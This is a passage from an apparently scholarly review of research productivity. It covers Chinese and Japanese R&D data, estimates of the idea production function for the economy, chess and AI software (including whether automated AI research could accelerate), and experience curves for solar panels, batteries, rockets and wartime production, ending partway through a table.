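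Part of the Chinese decline may also come from more complete reporting. The share of listed companies recorded as doing research rose from 40.3% in the first decade to 90.6% in the second, but some of these companies may have done research before they began to report it. The estimates cover only firms with research spending in both decades, so a switch from reporting none to reporting some does not affect them directly. However, the same firms may have reported only part of their early spending. If they reported a third of it, the error would add about 11 percentage points a year to both the estimated growth of effort and the estimated decline in productivity.

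The speed of the expansion also matters. Bloom and colleagues argued that gradual growth in research causes little duplication, but Chinese firms increased their research effort seven- to ninefold in a decade. If λ is three quarters, duplication would account for 5.5 percentage points of the 23.8% decline. Later recruits may also have been less able than the first researchers, as Ekerdt and Wu found in the United States, though nobody has measured this for China.

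Two decades of data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Each firm provides only one change, from one ten-year average to the next, so the data cannot distinguish a steady trend from a one-time drop. Unusual years also strongly affect the results. Like the US study, this one leaves out 2008 and 2009, which removes the 2008 Chinese stock market crash but keeps the boom of 2006 and 2007. This inflates early growth in market value, the measure with the steepest decline.

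### Japanese industries

In Japan, the result depends on whether the data include 2009. Miyagawa and Ishikawa (2019), in *On the Decline of R&D Efficiency*, studied industries instead of firms because many firms have negative productivity growth even over long periods. They divided each industry's TFP growth by its effective research, which is research spending divided by the industry's average hourly pay. They compared this ratio in 1996–2005 with the ratio in 2006–2015.

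Research productivity in Japanese manufacturing was 41% higher in the second decade than in the first if 2009 is excluded, but 35% lower if it is included. TFP fell sharply that year as factories lost orders and stood partly idle. The slump had little to do with research, so excluding 2009 seems right, but the 41% figure still includes some later growth that was recovery from the slump.

Trends also differed widely by industry. Excluding 2009, research productivity nearly tripled in chemicals and rose 2.7-fold in machinery, but fell by 12% in transport equipment and 39% in metals.

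For other countries, Miyagawa and Ishikawa used a similar European database and did not exclude 2009. The table gives research productivity in the second period as a multiple of the first, so 0.50 means it halved. The first period starts in 1997 for Germany, 1999 for the UK and 2000 for the United States.

| Country | Manufacturing, gross research | Manufacturing, net research | Information services, gross research |
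|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 0.65 | 1.01 | not calculable |
| France | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Germany | 0.50 | 0.77 | 3.80 |
| UK | 0.44 | not calculable | 0.25 |
| US | 0.06 | 1.23 | 0.22 |

Gross research is all research spending in a year. Net research is the growth of the accumulated research stock, after subtracting what has gone out of date. Research productivity in US manufacturing fell 94% by the gross measure but rose 23% by the net measure. Net research is the small difference between two large numbers, so a modest slowdown in spending can shrink it greatly and make each remaining unit look very productive. The gross figure for the United States is not reliable either. It compares six years starting in 2000 with a decade in which manufacturing TFP hardly grew, and when TFP growth is close to zero, measured research productivity is too, whatever caused the slow growth.

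Miyagawa and Ishikawa also conclude that research productivity fell especially fast in Japan's information services, but the support for this is weak. TFP in that industry fell in the second period, so the gross measure gives no usable ratio. The net measure gives a positive figure because the research stock was also shrinking, as they explain in a column on the study. But a fall in TFP divided by a fall in research is a poor measure of how well researchers were doing.

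They also replaced TFP growth with the number of new patent applications divided by the stock of existing patents. On this measure, research productivity in Japanese manufacturing fell by 44%, with declines in 12 of 14 industries. In general-purpose and production machinery it fell by 60%, although the TFP measure had shown a large rise for machinery. The patent measure tends to fall as the stock of patents grows. *R&D and Innovation*, a Bank of Japan study by Oh and Takahashi, finds a decline that is harder to explain this way. Its measure of accumulated innovation at Japanese listed firms, based on patent citations, has itself been shrinking since the mid-2000s.

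Miyagawa and Ishikawa used regressions to test whether the link between research and TFP growth weakened across 54 manufacturing industries. In the simplest version, the estimated effect of research was 37% smaller in the second decade. The difference was not statistically significant, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of more than half. The regressions also control for the year, which removes any decline that affected all industries equally.

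These mixed results have led to conflicting summaries. Miyagawa and Ishikawa, writing in Japanese, say there is no evidence of a marked decline in Japan. *Declining R&D efficiency*, Miyagawa's later essay for the OECD, cites the same study as having found a marked decline.

Even if Japan's national decline is real, its researchers may not have become less productive. Miyagawa and Ishikawa cite work by Kenta Ikeuchi and others, who found that companies had moved research facilities abroad. This lowered the return on research for the country as a whole, but the facilities that stayed in Japan were as effective as before.

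### The world's largest research spenders

ECOOM's *R&D productivity*, a 2025 policy brief by Dirk Czarnitzki and Hugo Confraria for the European Commission, covers more countries with a single method. It follows the 2,500 companies that spend the most on research, which account for 85% to 90% of business research worldwide. Czarnitzki and Confraria count only inventions for which a company sought patents in at least two of the five largest patent offices. This leaves out minor inventions that companies patent only at home.

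They estimate the elasticity of patents to research spending, as Fort and colleagues did for US employers. The last column below shows a simpler measure, calculated from their averages for patents and inflation-adjusted spending per firm.

| Region | Elasticity, 2004–2007 | Elasticity, 2016–2019 | Change in patents per euro of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.62 (2008–2010) | 0.61 | about +16% |
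| EU | 0.19 | 0.15 | −32% |
| Japan | 0.32 | 0.28 | −37% |
| US | 0.25 | 0.18 | −57% |

The elasticity of sales per worker to research also fell in all four regions, by 8% in China and the United States, 13% in the EU and 22% in Japan.

For the United States, this seems to contradict Fort and colleagues, who found that the elasticity of patents had risen. But Czarnitzki and Confraria look only at the biggest spenders. Fort and colleagues also found fewer patents per research dollar among listed companies, so smaller and private firms may have done better.

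Chinese companies' patents per euro held up between 2008 and 2019, a period that overlaps with much of the decline that Boeing and Hünermund report. This does not suggest a collapse in the supply of inventions. But the average Chinese company in the sample had only 5 patented inventions a year at first and 12 at the end, so the estimate of the change is imprecise.

### Why these studies give no β

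Boeing and Hünermund report the decline in research productivity but not the growth rate of output, and calculating β requires both. For German sales, β would be about 0.8 if sales grew by 10% a year, as they did in the US sample, and 1.6 if they grew by 5%. Czarnitzki and Confraria, like Fort and colleagues, estimate elasticities that are closer to λ than to β. Miyagawa and Ishikawa report ratios between periods, and in some industries TFP fell, which would make β negative or meaningless.

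A β would also be hard to interpret for countries that are catching up. Their technology improves partly because of research done abroad, which their own research spending doesn't include. When that source of growth runs out, the calculation counts the slowdown as their own research getting harder.

Miyagawa's later essay contains enough data to roughly estimate β for Japanese manufacturing. The last row is TFP growth divided by effective research, with the first period set to 100.

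| | 1995–2000 | 2000–2010 | 2010–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP growth, per year | 1.96% | 1.80% | 0.85% |
| Effective research (2000 = 1) | 0.98 | 1.08 | 1.13 |
| Research productivity | 100 | 83 | 38 |

Between the midpoints of the first and last periods, research productivity fell by about 5.9% a year while TFP grew by 1.6%, so β is about 3.7. Dividing the growth of effort by the growth of TFP gives about 0.5. The two estimates differ so much because research effort rose by only 15%, and nearly all of the decline in research productivity came from slower TFP growth, which the second calculation does not account for.

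Japan therefore shows what can happen when a country almost stops adding researchers. With a β of 3, roughly the US value, the idea production function predicts that TFP growth would slow from 1.96% to about 1.0% by the 2010s, not far from the actual 0.85%. The timing fits less well, since it predicts 1.4% for 2000–2010, when growth was still 1.8% despite the slump of 2009. Japan's slowdown came later and more abruptly than it would have if research had steadily become harder, and Miyagawa notes that TFP also depends on workers' skills and how companies are organized.

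## Statistical estimates, including software

The two values of β calculated for Japanese manufacturing, 0.5 and 3.7, have no error bars. Each is a single ratio of two trends, which doesn't show how much the result might have changed if a few years had gone differently. Such a ratio also cannot separate λ from β, so Bloom and colleagues had to assume that λ was 1. Nor does it account for any effect of progress on effort. Companies and governments may spend more on research when it is going well, or when it has stalled.

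Statistical methods can put error bars on these estimates. They can separate λ from β only with the right kind of data, and they rarely correct for the effect of progress on research effort. Erdil and colleagues compare four such methods and apply them to the US economy, a chess program and four other kinds of software.

### Why steady growth hides λ and β

If output and research effort both grow at constant rates, the steady-growth rule from the first section implies that λ/β equals g_A/g_S. Any λ and β with that ratio fit the data equally well, because α can be adjusted to give the right growth rate.

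From 1948 to 2014, US research effort grew by 5.15% a year and TFP by 1.41%, which makes the returns ratio 0.27. If both had grown at constant rates, a λ of 1 with a β of 3.7 would fit the data as well as a λ of 0.5 with a β of 1.8. Setting both parameters to zero would also fit, and would mean that technology improves regardless of what researchers do.

Separating these cases requires departures from steady growth, such as a decade in which effort surged but technology was no further advanced than usual. The US data contain few of them. Research effort and TFP have a correlation of 0.974, and by Erdil and colleagues' rule of thumb, a correlation of ρ multiplies the useful sample size by 1 − ρ². For estimating λ and β separately, 67 years of data are therefore equivalent to about three. This problem affects estimates of the ratio λ/β much less.

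### Four methods

The simplest method, the ratio of average growth rates, needs only two numbers and is exact under steady growth. It also works well if effort keeps rising and λ is large, because the level of technology then depends mostly on the latest research. It can be very inaccurate if λ is small and growth is still settling towards its long-run rate.

Linear regression uses the whole series. Taking logarithms of the idea production function gives

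ln g_A = ln α − β × ln A + λ × ln S + error

Each period supplies one data point, and the regression finds the best-fitting α, β and λ, along with their standard errors. Estimating three unknowns requires growth rates for at least three periods, or four with the simplest kind of noise, and usefully precise estimates need many more. The periods must be short, because the method treats effort as roughly constant within each one. Technology must also improve in every period, because a zero or negative growth rate has no logarithm. US TFP fell between 1976 and 1983, so Erdil and colleagues could not use this method for the US economy.

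Maximum likelihood avoids that restriction by including luck in the model. One version is

dA/A = α × A^(−β) × S^λ × dt + σ × A^(−β/2) × S^(λ/2) × dW

The first term is the usual idea production function over a short time, dt. The second adds random shocks, dW, whose size depends on σ. Doubling S^λ has the same effect as doubling the length of the period, so expected progress doubles and the typical random deviation rises by a factor of √2. A computer then searches for the parameters that make the observed history most probable.

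This method can handle years of decline and, with a different type of shock, sudden jumps. But it needs a lot of data, and the wrong assumption about the shocks can bias the results. Erdil and colleagues find that even a small change in how the shocks depend on effort can substantially alter the estimates.

Bayesian estimation can work with very little data. It begins with a prior, a range of values that seem plausible in advance, and gives more weight to the values that predict the data well. Erdil and colleagues chose a wide prior with a median of 1 for both λ and β, which implied a 90% chance that their ratio lay between 0.03 and 37.5. A single average growth rate narrowed that range greatly.

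A single data point isn't enough to test whether the model is right, though, and the prior still strongly influences the estimates. Erdil and colleagues chose a prior under which effort and output both typically grow steadily, which pulls their Bayesian estimates towards the simple ratio of growth rates.

### The US economy

For US TFP, maximum likelihood gives a λ of 1.33 and a β of 5.42, with standard errors of 0.82 and 2.51. The ratio of λ to β is about 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06 if λ is positive. This is equivalent to a β of 4 when λ is 1. That is somewhat above the 3.1 that Bloom and colleagues reported, but the difference is within the margin of error.

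The estimate of λ is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.13). Erdil and colleagues conclude that the data do not particularly support the idea that a growing research workforce drove TFP growth, and that anyone who believes this must do so for other reasons. They think this strengthens Guzey and colleagues' complaint that the choice of research measure is arbitrary.

However, the result is weak evidence about whether research matters, because with a standard error of 0.82, an estimate of exactly 1 would also fail the test. Evidence that research raises productivity has to come from comparisons with more variation in effort, such as between manufacturers that faced different tax credits.

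### Computer chess

Chess provides better data. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, regularly measure how much each new version has improved in Elo points, the standard rating of playing strength. On their scale, doubling the program's computing time adds about 99 points, so Erdil and colleagues counted a 99-point gain from better code as a doubling of efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests a day on Fishtest, the platform where developers try out proposed changes.

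The 255 data points and a much weaker correlation between effort and output made it possible to estimate both parameters. The estimates are 0.39 for λ (standard error 0.08) and 0.48 for β (standard error 0.07). The estimated ratio λ/β is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true ratio could plausibly be slightly above 1.

The simple ratio of growth rates is 2.4, almost three times as high, because efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by only 23%. With the fitted parameters, efficiency could not keep growing that fast. Its growth rate changes by λ × g_S − β × g_A, which is a fall of about 17% a year at those averages. Using the simple ratio means treating rapid early progress as the long-run trend.

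The effect of testing on progress is statistically significant (p = 0.004). Erdil and colleagues also fitted the model to the first 80% of the data and used it to predict the rest. The model with testing assigned the later data about 16 times the probability that a model without testing did. This is modest support. They chose 80% so that the fitted period would include a large jump in 2020, when Stockfish adopted a neural network.

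Developers may also run more tests when they have promising ideas, which would make the estimate of λ too high, or when progress stalls, which would make it too low. Economists usually deal with this by finding an outside event that changes effort but has no other effect on progress. Erdil and colleagues looked for such an event and found none.

### Other kinds of software

For the remaining fields, they had only an average rate of improvement:

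- **Computer vision:** the computing power needed to train a program to a given accuracy halved every 9 months from 2012 to 2022.
- **Reinforcement learning**, in which programs learn by trial and error: the amount of experience needed halved every 11 months from 2015 to 2019.
- **SAT solvers**, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true: efficiency doubled every 2 years from 1997 to 2018.
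- **Linear programming**, which finds the best plan under a set of constraints: efficiency rose 9-fold from 1998 to 2018.

Research effort is the number of different authors who published on each topic, according to the OpenAlex publication database. The ranges in the table have a 90% chance of containing the true ratio if the model is right. The ranges for the economy and chess come from the standard errors.

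| Field | Method | Returns ratio, λ/β | 90% range | Simple ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | Maximum likelihood | 0.25 | 0.16–0.34 | 0.27 |
| Computer chess | Maximum likelihood | 0.83 | 0.58–1.07 | 2.4 |
| Computer vision | Bayesian | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | Bayesian | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | Bayesian | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | Bayesian | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |

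The Bayesian medians are close to the simple ratios, as expected, since the prior was built around those ratios. If any of these fields slowed down the way chess did, the data could not show it, and the true ratio could be much lower. The high figure for SAT solvers is especially uncertain because Erdil and colleagues had no direct measurement of the doubling time. They estimated it from a study's finding that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, assuming that hardware doubled every two years.

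Even so, every software estimate is well above the one for the US economy. The researchers place most weight on chess, according to *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, their research group Epoch AI's summary of the study.

### Why a ratio above 1 matters

As long as people do the research, a ratio above 1 only means that technology grows faster than the research staff. It has a further meaning if AI systems do all the research. Let A be the amount of research work that AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and suppose the hardware stays fixed. When better software doubles A, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort is then S = c × A, where c is a constant, and the idea production function becomes

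g_A = α × c^λ × A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, each improvement speeds up the next, so progress accelerates even without more hardware or people. If λ is smaller, progress slows. With the median parameters for computer vision, doubling A multiplies progress by 2.7 through the extra researchers and divides it by 2.0 because ideas are harder to find, so growth speeds up by about a third. With the parameters for chess, each doubling slows growth by 6%.

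The measures in the table match this argument only loosely. The number of AI researchers depends on how much computing power it takes to run AI, but the vision figures measure the computing power needed to train it, and the reinforcement learning figures measure how much experience it needs. The threshold also falls below 1 if growth pays for more hardware. In an example by Erdil and colleagues, machines do the research and the economy keeps building more of them. Growth then accelerates if the returns ratio plus the exponent on capital in production exceeds 1.

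Acceleration also requires AI to take over research tasks quickly enough that the remaining human tasks don't hold back the rest. Training runs can take three months or more, regardless of the number of researchers. Experiments need computing power too. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, found that researchers can substitute for computing power unless experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. In that case, researchers and computing power are strong complements, and fixed hardware could stop the acceleration whatever the ratio.

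### Re-estimates since 2025

Several researchers have since made new estimates for AI software. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) compared rates of improvement with the growth of research inputs and estimated a range of 1 to 4. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden started from computer vision and adjusted for limited computing power and for AI becoming smarter as well as more numerous. Their median estimate was 1.2, and they gave about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate.

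Ho and Whitfill reused the Bayesian method in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also from 2025, and added language models. The 90% range for computer vision moved down slightly, from 0.82–2.42 to 0.73–2.09, and the range for reinforcement learning from 0.46–3.67 to 0.38–2.71. The median for language models is 1.89, and their 90% range is the only one of the three entirely above 1.

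They also made an estimate from OpenAI's own growth after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The company's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models improved about 3-fold. In continuously compounded rates, with computing power given a weight of two-thirds because that is roughly its share of research spending, the ratio is

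1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This leaves out academic research, which OpenAI also draws on. Ho and Whitfill think academic inputs have grown more slowly, so including them would raise the ratio.

The newest estimate, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), is based mainly on the computing power needed to run AI, which is the measure the threshold requires. One source tracks the decline in the computing power models need to reach a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions. Tadepalli combined this decline with three estimates of training efficiency and divided the result by the growth of staff at AI companies.

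| Estimate | Evidence | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | not given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | OpenAI's staff and computing power | 0.96 | not given |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

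Two years of new work have therefore barely narrowed the uncertainty, and most of the ranges still include 1. Allowing for experiments changes the estimates much more. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if computing power accounts for two-thirds of research input and stops growing, the effective ratio falls by two-thirds, to about 0.6 for language models and 0.4 for computer vision. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments, and applying the same weights would reduce its figure of 1.07 to about 0.3. The two-thirds share is a rough estimate based on OpenAI's 2024 budget and the assumption that the company divides its spending efficiently.

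The historical data may also overstate software's contribution. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that software and computing power grew together, and that some improvements, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, save far more computing power in large training runs than in small ones. Such gains would be smaller if hardware were fixed. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and including them would raise the ratio.

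Many weak researchers cannot always replace a strong one, so Tadepalli adds a second condition. The share of research tasks that AI can do must also grow fast enough, or the tasks left to humans will limit progress. Tadepalli measures this with the length of the tasks that AI can complete and gets a ratio of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. Both ratios exceed 1 in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability. The cost of running AI is usually the tighter limit, and uncertainty about how fast that cost is falling accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome.

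How fast progress would accelerate depends on the difference between λ and β, so even a precise estimate of their ratio would not be enough to calculate it. Using the averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, Chan and colleagues calculate that software progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. But a λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, which Ho and Whitfill call unrealistic. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's economic effects, uses a λ of 0.4. With that value and the same ratio, the tenfold speed-up would take about four and a half years.

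## Experience curves and research effort as rival explanations

All the estimates so far attribute progress to research. Engineers and energy economists more often attribute it to production, arguing that the more of a product an industry has made, the more cheaply it can make the next one. The two explanations usually fit past data equally well, but they lead to different predictions about what extra researchers could achieve without extra factories.

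### One history, two models

The engineer Theodore Wright observed in 1936 that the cost of making an airplane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. Economists call this pattern Wright's law, or an experience curve. With C for the cost of one unit and X for cumulative production, meaning everything made so far,

C = c × X^(−b)

Here c is the cost of the first unit and b is the experience exponent. Each doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the cost falls by a fraction 1 − 2^(−b), often called the learning rate. Engineers still plan with this formula. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), for example, applies it to the magnets and lasers of fusion plants.

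An experience curve and a research model can both fit the same cost history perfectly. Suppose a product's cost falls by 10% a year while production grows by 30% and research effort by 5%, all at steady, continuously compounded rates. Cumulative production then also grows by 30% a year, so the experience exponent is 10/30, or 0.33, and cost falls by about 21% each time cumulative production doubles. In the research model, the output measure is the number of units a dollar buys, which grows by 10% a year. With λ = 1, β is 5/10, or 0.5.

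The forecasts of the experience curve and the research model differ once a growth rate changes. If yearly production stopped growing, cumulative production would rise 4-fold over the next decade instead of 20-fold. The experience curve predicts that cost would then fall by 37%. The research model predicts a fall of 63%, the same as before, as long as research effort keeps growing.

### Forecasting tests

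*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six formulas on 62 technologies, from chemicals to computer memory. One was Wright's law, and another was a generalized Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year regardless of production. The others used yearly production, cumulative production a year earlier, or two of these variables together. For each past year, the researchers fitted every formula to the data available by then and compared its forecasts with later costs.

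Wright's law forecast best, but the simple time trend did almost as well. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. A formula that combined time with cumulative production fit past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

The near tie arises because production grew exponentially for almost all of these technologies. When production grows exponentially, a curve based on production and a curve based on time are the same, as the economist Devendra Sahal had pointed out decades earlier.

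None of the six formulas includes research effort, so comparing them does not directly test the research model. That model also predicts a steady time trend if research effort grows steadily. Wright's formula performed slightly better than the others, but this does not prove that production itself lowers costs, because cumulative production may be a proxy for all the effort an industry has invested.

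Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, ran a similar test on 51 technologies. Their Wright's law forecasts used each industry's actual future production, which a real forecaster wouldn't know, but still only slightly outperformed the time trend. Cumulative production rarely departs far from a steady trend, because a running total smooths out booms and slumps.

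Some of their estimates show how far the exponent depends on production growth:

| Technology | Cost decline, per year | Growth of cumulative production, per year | Experience exponent | Cost decline per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 50% | 58% | 0.85 | 44% |
| Solar panels | 12% | 32% | 0.38 | 23% |
| Beer | 3.6% | 15% | 0.24 | 15% |
| Wind turbines | 3.8% | 36% | 0.07 | 5% |
| Milk | 2.0% | 0.7% | 2.59 | 83% |

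The annual rates are continuously compounded, and the milk figures use a measure of performance in place of cost. Milk's exponent implies that doubling cumulative output cuts costs by 83%, which nobody would expect of a dairy industry. The exponent is high because production hardly grew while efficiency improved for other reasons. Beer and wind turbines improved at nearly the same yearly rate, but wind's exponent is much lower because its production grew faster. Like β, the experience exponent is a ratio of two trends, and it is little evidence about causes when one of them is close to zero.

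### When the forecasts will separate

Solar power may soon provide a better test, because its production cannot keep growing at the present rate. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, calculate that at that rate solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036. They forecast that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if costs keep following a time trend, and $12 to $15 if costs follow Wright's law and deployment slows in a plausible way. They consider the choice between the two methods unresolved.

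Even this test will not cleanly separate the effects of production from those of research. If sales level off, companies may also slow the growth of their research budgets, and the research model would then predict a slowdown too.

Their figures for wind are also evidence against using a single exponent for a whole technology. Turbine costs have fallen by about 4% a year since 1980. The other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have shown no downward trend in almost three decades, despite enormous growth in production. Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that larger turbines are cheaper per unit of power but harder to install. They expect the cost of wind power to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour, because the total falls more slowly as turbines become a smaller share of it. For solar farms, panel costs and other costs have both fallen by about 12% a year.

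Forecasters have also erred in the other direction. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review, describes a comparison of expert judgments with both kinds of formula for six energy technologies. All the methods tended to predict slower cost declines than occurred.

### Nordhaus's objection

The economist William Nordhaus argued that experience curves exaggerate the effect of production. Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, was concerned with climate models, many of which assume that building more solar panels or wind turbines makes them cheaper at the historical rate. His argument rests on two relationships:

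cost decline = a + b × production growth

production growth = d + ε × cost decline

The true experience exponent is b, and a is the yearly progress that would occur without any production, from research or from advances in other industries. Demand would grow by d a year at constant prices, and customers buy ε percent more for each 1% fall in price. An ordinary experience curve ignores a, and simply divides the cost decline by production growth. Dividing the first equation by production growth shows what this gives:

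measured exponent = b + a / production growth

The measured exponent is therefore too high whenever progress has any other source. In the worked example, suppose that production has no effect on cost (b = 0) and that outside progress lowers cost by 10% a year. If ε is 1, lower prices raise sales by 10% a year, and other growth in demand can supply the remaining 20% of the 30% annual growth in production. An economist would then measure an exponent of 0.33, even though the true one is zero. A government that subsidized production in the hope of a 21% saving per doubling would not lower costs by doing so.

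The error is largest where production grows slowly, as with milk. Estimating a and b together would avoid it, but only if production growth varies enough to distinguish them. The same problem arises with λ and β when growth is steady.

### Wartime production

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used US weapons production during the Second World War to separate the effects of experience and time on costs. The government bought weapons because it needed them, not because they had become cheaper. In March 1942 its War Production Board listed three criteria for awarding contracts, and price was not among them. Output also surged and then fell back, so experience did not grow steadily with time.

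Production of Ford's M-20 armored car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labor needed for each car kept falling. Cumulative production or a time trend fits this pattern better than yearly output does.

The economists assembled three sets of data and estimated how monthly changes in cost depended on experience and on a constant trend:

| Data | Series | Exponent, experience only | Exponent with trend | Cost decline per doubling, with trend | Share of decline due to trend |
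|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor hours for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 152 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of military products | 523 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 4% | 60% |
| Contract price indexes | 7 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 7% | 54% |

The 2022 version of *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* keeps the earlier conclusion that experience and the trend contributed in roughly equal amounts. For unit costs and contract prices, adding a trend cuts the exponent by more than 40%, which supports Nordhaus. But the exponent stays above zero, so his most extreme case does not describe these products.

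The labor figures are the most precise but are hard to interpret. Their trend implies that labor hours would have fallen by about 23% a year without added experience, which is far too fast for general technological progress. Factories were adding machinery during the war, and machinery saves labor even if it does not lower total cost as much. The contract prices are the weakest evidence. When Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer let the trend differ between branches of the military, the effect of experience disappeared, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out the original value.

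The wartime study separates the effect of production from that of time, but not from that of research. Military research grew very fast, and nobody has found monthly figures for it by product. If research lowered costs, it could have inflated the estimates of both the experience effect and the trend. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer doubt that this explains their results, because military research often aimed at better weapons instead of cheaper ones. For the same reason, the war provides poor evidence of how far research can cut costs. Factories mostly produced fixed designs in huge numbers, which favors learning by repetition.

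### Curves with both production and research

The obvious next step is to put both causes into one equation. With K for all the research effort to date, a two-factor curve is

C = c × X^(−b) × K^(−r)

If production has no effect and λ is 1, the research exponent, r, is 1/β, for the reason given in the section on agriculture.

In the worked example, accumulated research grows by 5% a year and cumulative production by 30%, so any pair of exponents fits if

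30 × b + 5 × r = 10

Production explains the whole fall in costs if b is 0.33 and r is 0, while research explains it all if b is 0 and r is 2, which gives the β of 0.5 calculated earlier. If each explains half, b is 0.17 and r is 1, so research has a β of 1. Nordhaus's objection therefore applies to β as well. If production also lowered costs, a β calculated from research alone is too low, and extra research will lower costs by less than that β implies.

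Economists have fitted two-factor curves to wind power, batteries and other energy technologies, but the results are fragile. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer review several of these studies. Maria Papineau found that adding a time trend greatly reduced the estimated effect of production on the cost of renewable energy. Patrik Söderholm and Thomas Sundqvist found that a trend changed some of their estimates by similarly large amounts. In the versions that included research, the trend mostly displaced the effect of research and left the effect of production fairly stable. Ziegler, Song and Trancik (2021) warn in *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* that such models can easily overfit the short data series available. They also object that even a good fit would not show which changes to a battery made it cheaper.

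Production and research may also be hard to separate because companies do more research on products they expect to sell in large numbers. In a study of a chemical company, Gavin Sinclair, Steven Klepper and Wesley Cohen found that experience and cost were most closely linked for products that had their own research projects. They argued that high past production makes research more worthwhile, and that the research then lowers the cost. Someone using an experience curve would attribute the whole saving to production.

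### What made solar panels, batteries and rockets cheaper

Another approach starts with the product itself. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, wrote an equation for the cost of a solar panel. In simplified form, it is

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + plant costs) / (watts per panel × yield)

Plant costs include labor, electricity and equipment, and yield is the share of production that is not faulty. They then calculated how much each variable contributed to the fall in cost.

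| | 1980 | 2001 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per watt, 2015 dollars | $29.07 | $4.08 | $1.08 |
| Share of sunlight converted to electricity | 8% | 13% | 15.2% |
| Silicon price per kilogram, 2015 dollars | $126 | $36 | $26 |
| Thickness of silicon, micrometers | 500 | 300 | 180 |
| Yield | 75% | 86% | 95% |
| Typical plant output, megawatts per year | 1 | 13 | 1,000 |

Higher efficiency would have cut the cost per watt by 47% if nothing else had changed. The other improvements multiplied its effect, so adding up such figures would give more than the total decline. Kavlak and colleagues divide the overlap among the variables and attribute almost 25% of the decline to efficiency.

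They then assigned each change to research, economies of scale or learning by doing. Research contributed the most over the whole period from 1980 to 2012, but economies of scale nearly matched it after 2001 because plants grew so much. They estimated with their scaling formula that larger plants cut plant costs per panel by about 34% between 1980 and 2001 and by about 63% between 2001 and 2012. Learning by doing, the mechanism people usually associate with Wright's law, contributed less than either.

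Lithium-ion batteries show a similar pattern. Their price has fallen by about 97% since 1991. Ziegler and colleagues attribute 38% of the cost decline between the late 1990s and the early 2010s to storing more charge in each cell, 18% to cheaper cathode materials and 14% to lower non-material costs. They estimate that research produced more than half of the total decline, mostly through chemistry and materials science, and that economies of scale contributed less.

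These breakdowns are better evidence about causes than a fitted curve, but they require judgment. A factory might raise its yield because workers gained experience or because engineers studied the process, and the analyst has to decide which. The breakdowns also don't provide an estimate of β, because they estimate how much of the progress came from research without measuring how many researchers it took.

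For rockets, repetition explains only a small part of the experience curve. *From Sputnik to Starship* (Terzi and Nicoli, 2026) used data on more than 4,400 launches to calculate the average cost of sending a kilogram to orbit. The cost fell from about $87,000 in 1960 to $3,900 in 2025, or by 21% for each doubling of the total payload launched. Wright's law fitted slightly better than a time trend, explaining 79% of the variation, compared with 74% for the time trend.

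Within a family of similar rockets, however, cost fell by only about 6% per doubling. Before 1995, the cost within families rose, and the average fell only because customers moved to cheaper rockets. Since then, falling costs within families have also contributed, but less than the switch to cheaper rockets. Engineers had to design those rockets, so much of the apparent learning came from new designs. Part of it may also reflect competition, since governments once used their own rockets whatever the cost.

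### More AI research without more production

Suppose AI systems immediately doubled research effort in the industry from the worked example, and effort then kept growing by 5% a year. The table compares this with two other cases. Each figure is the total fall in cost over ten years. The middle column uses the two-factor curve in which production and research each explain half of past progress.

| Change | Only production matters | Each explains half | Only research matters |
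|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| Yearly production stops growing | 37% | 52% | 63% |
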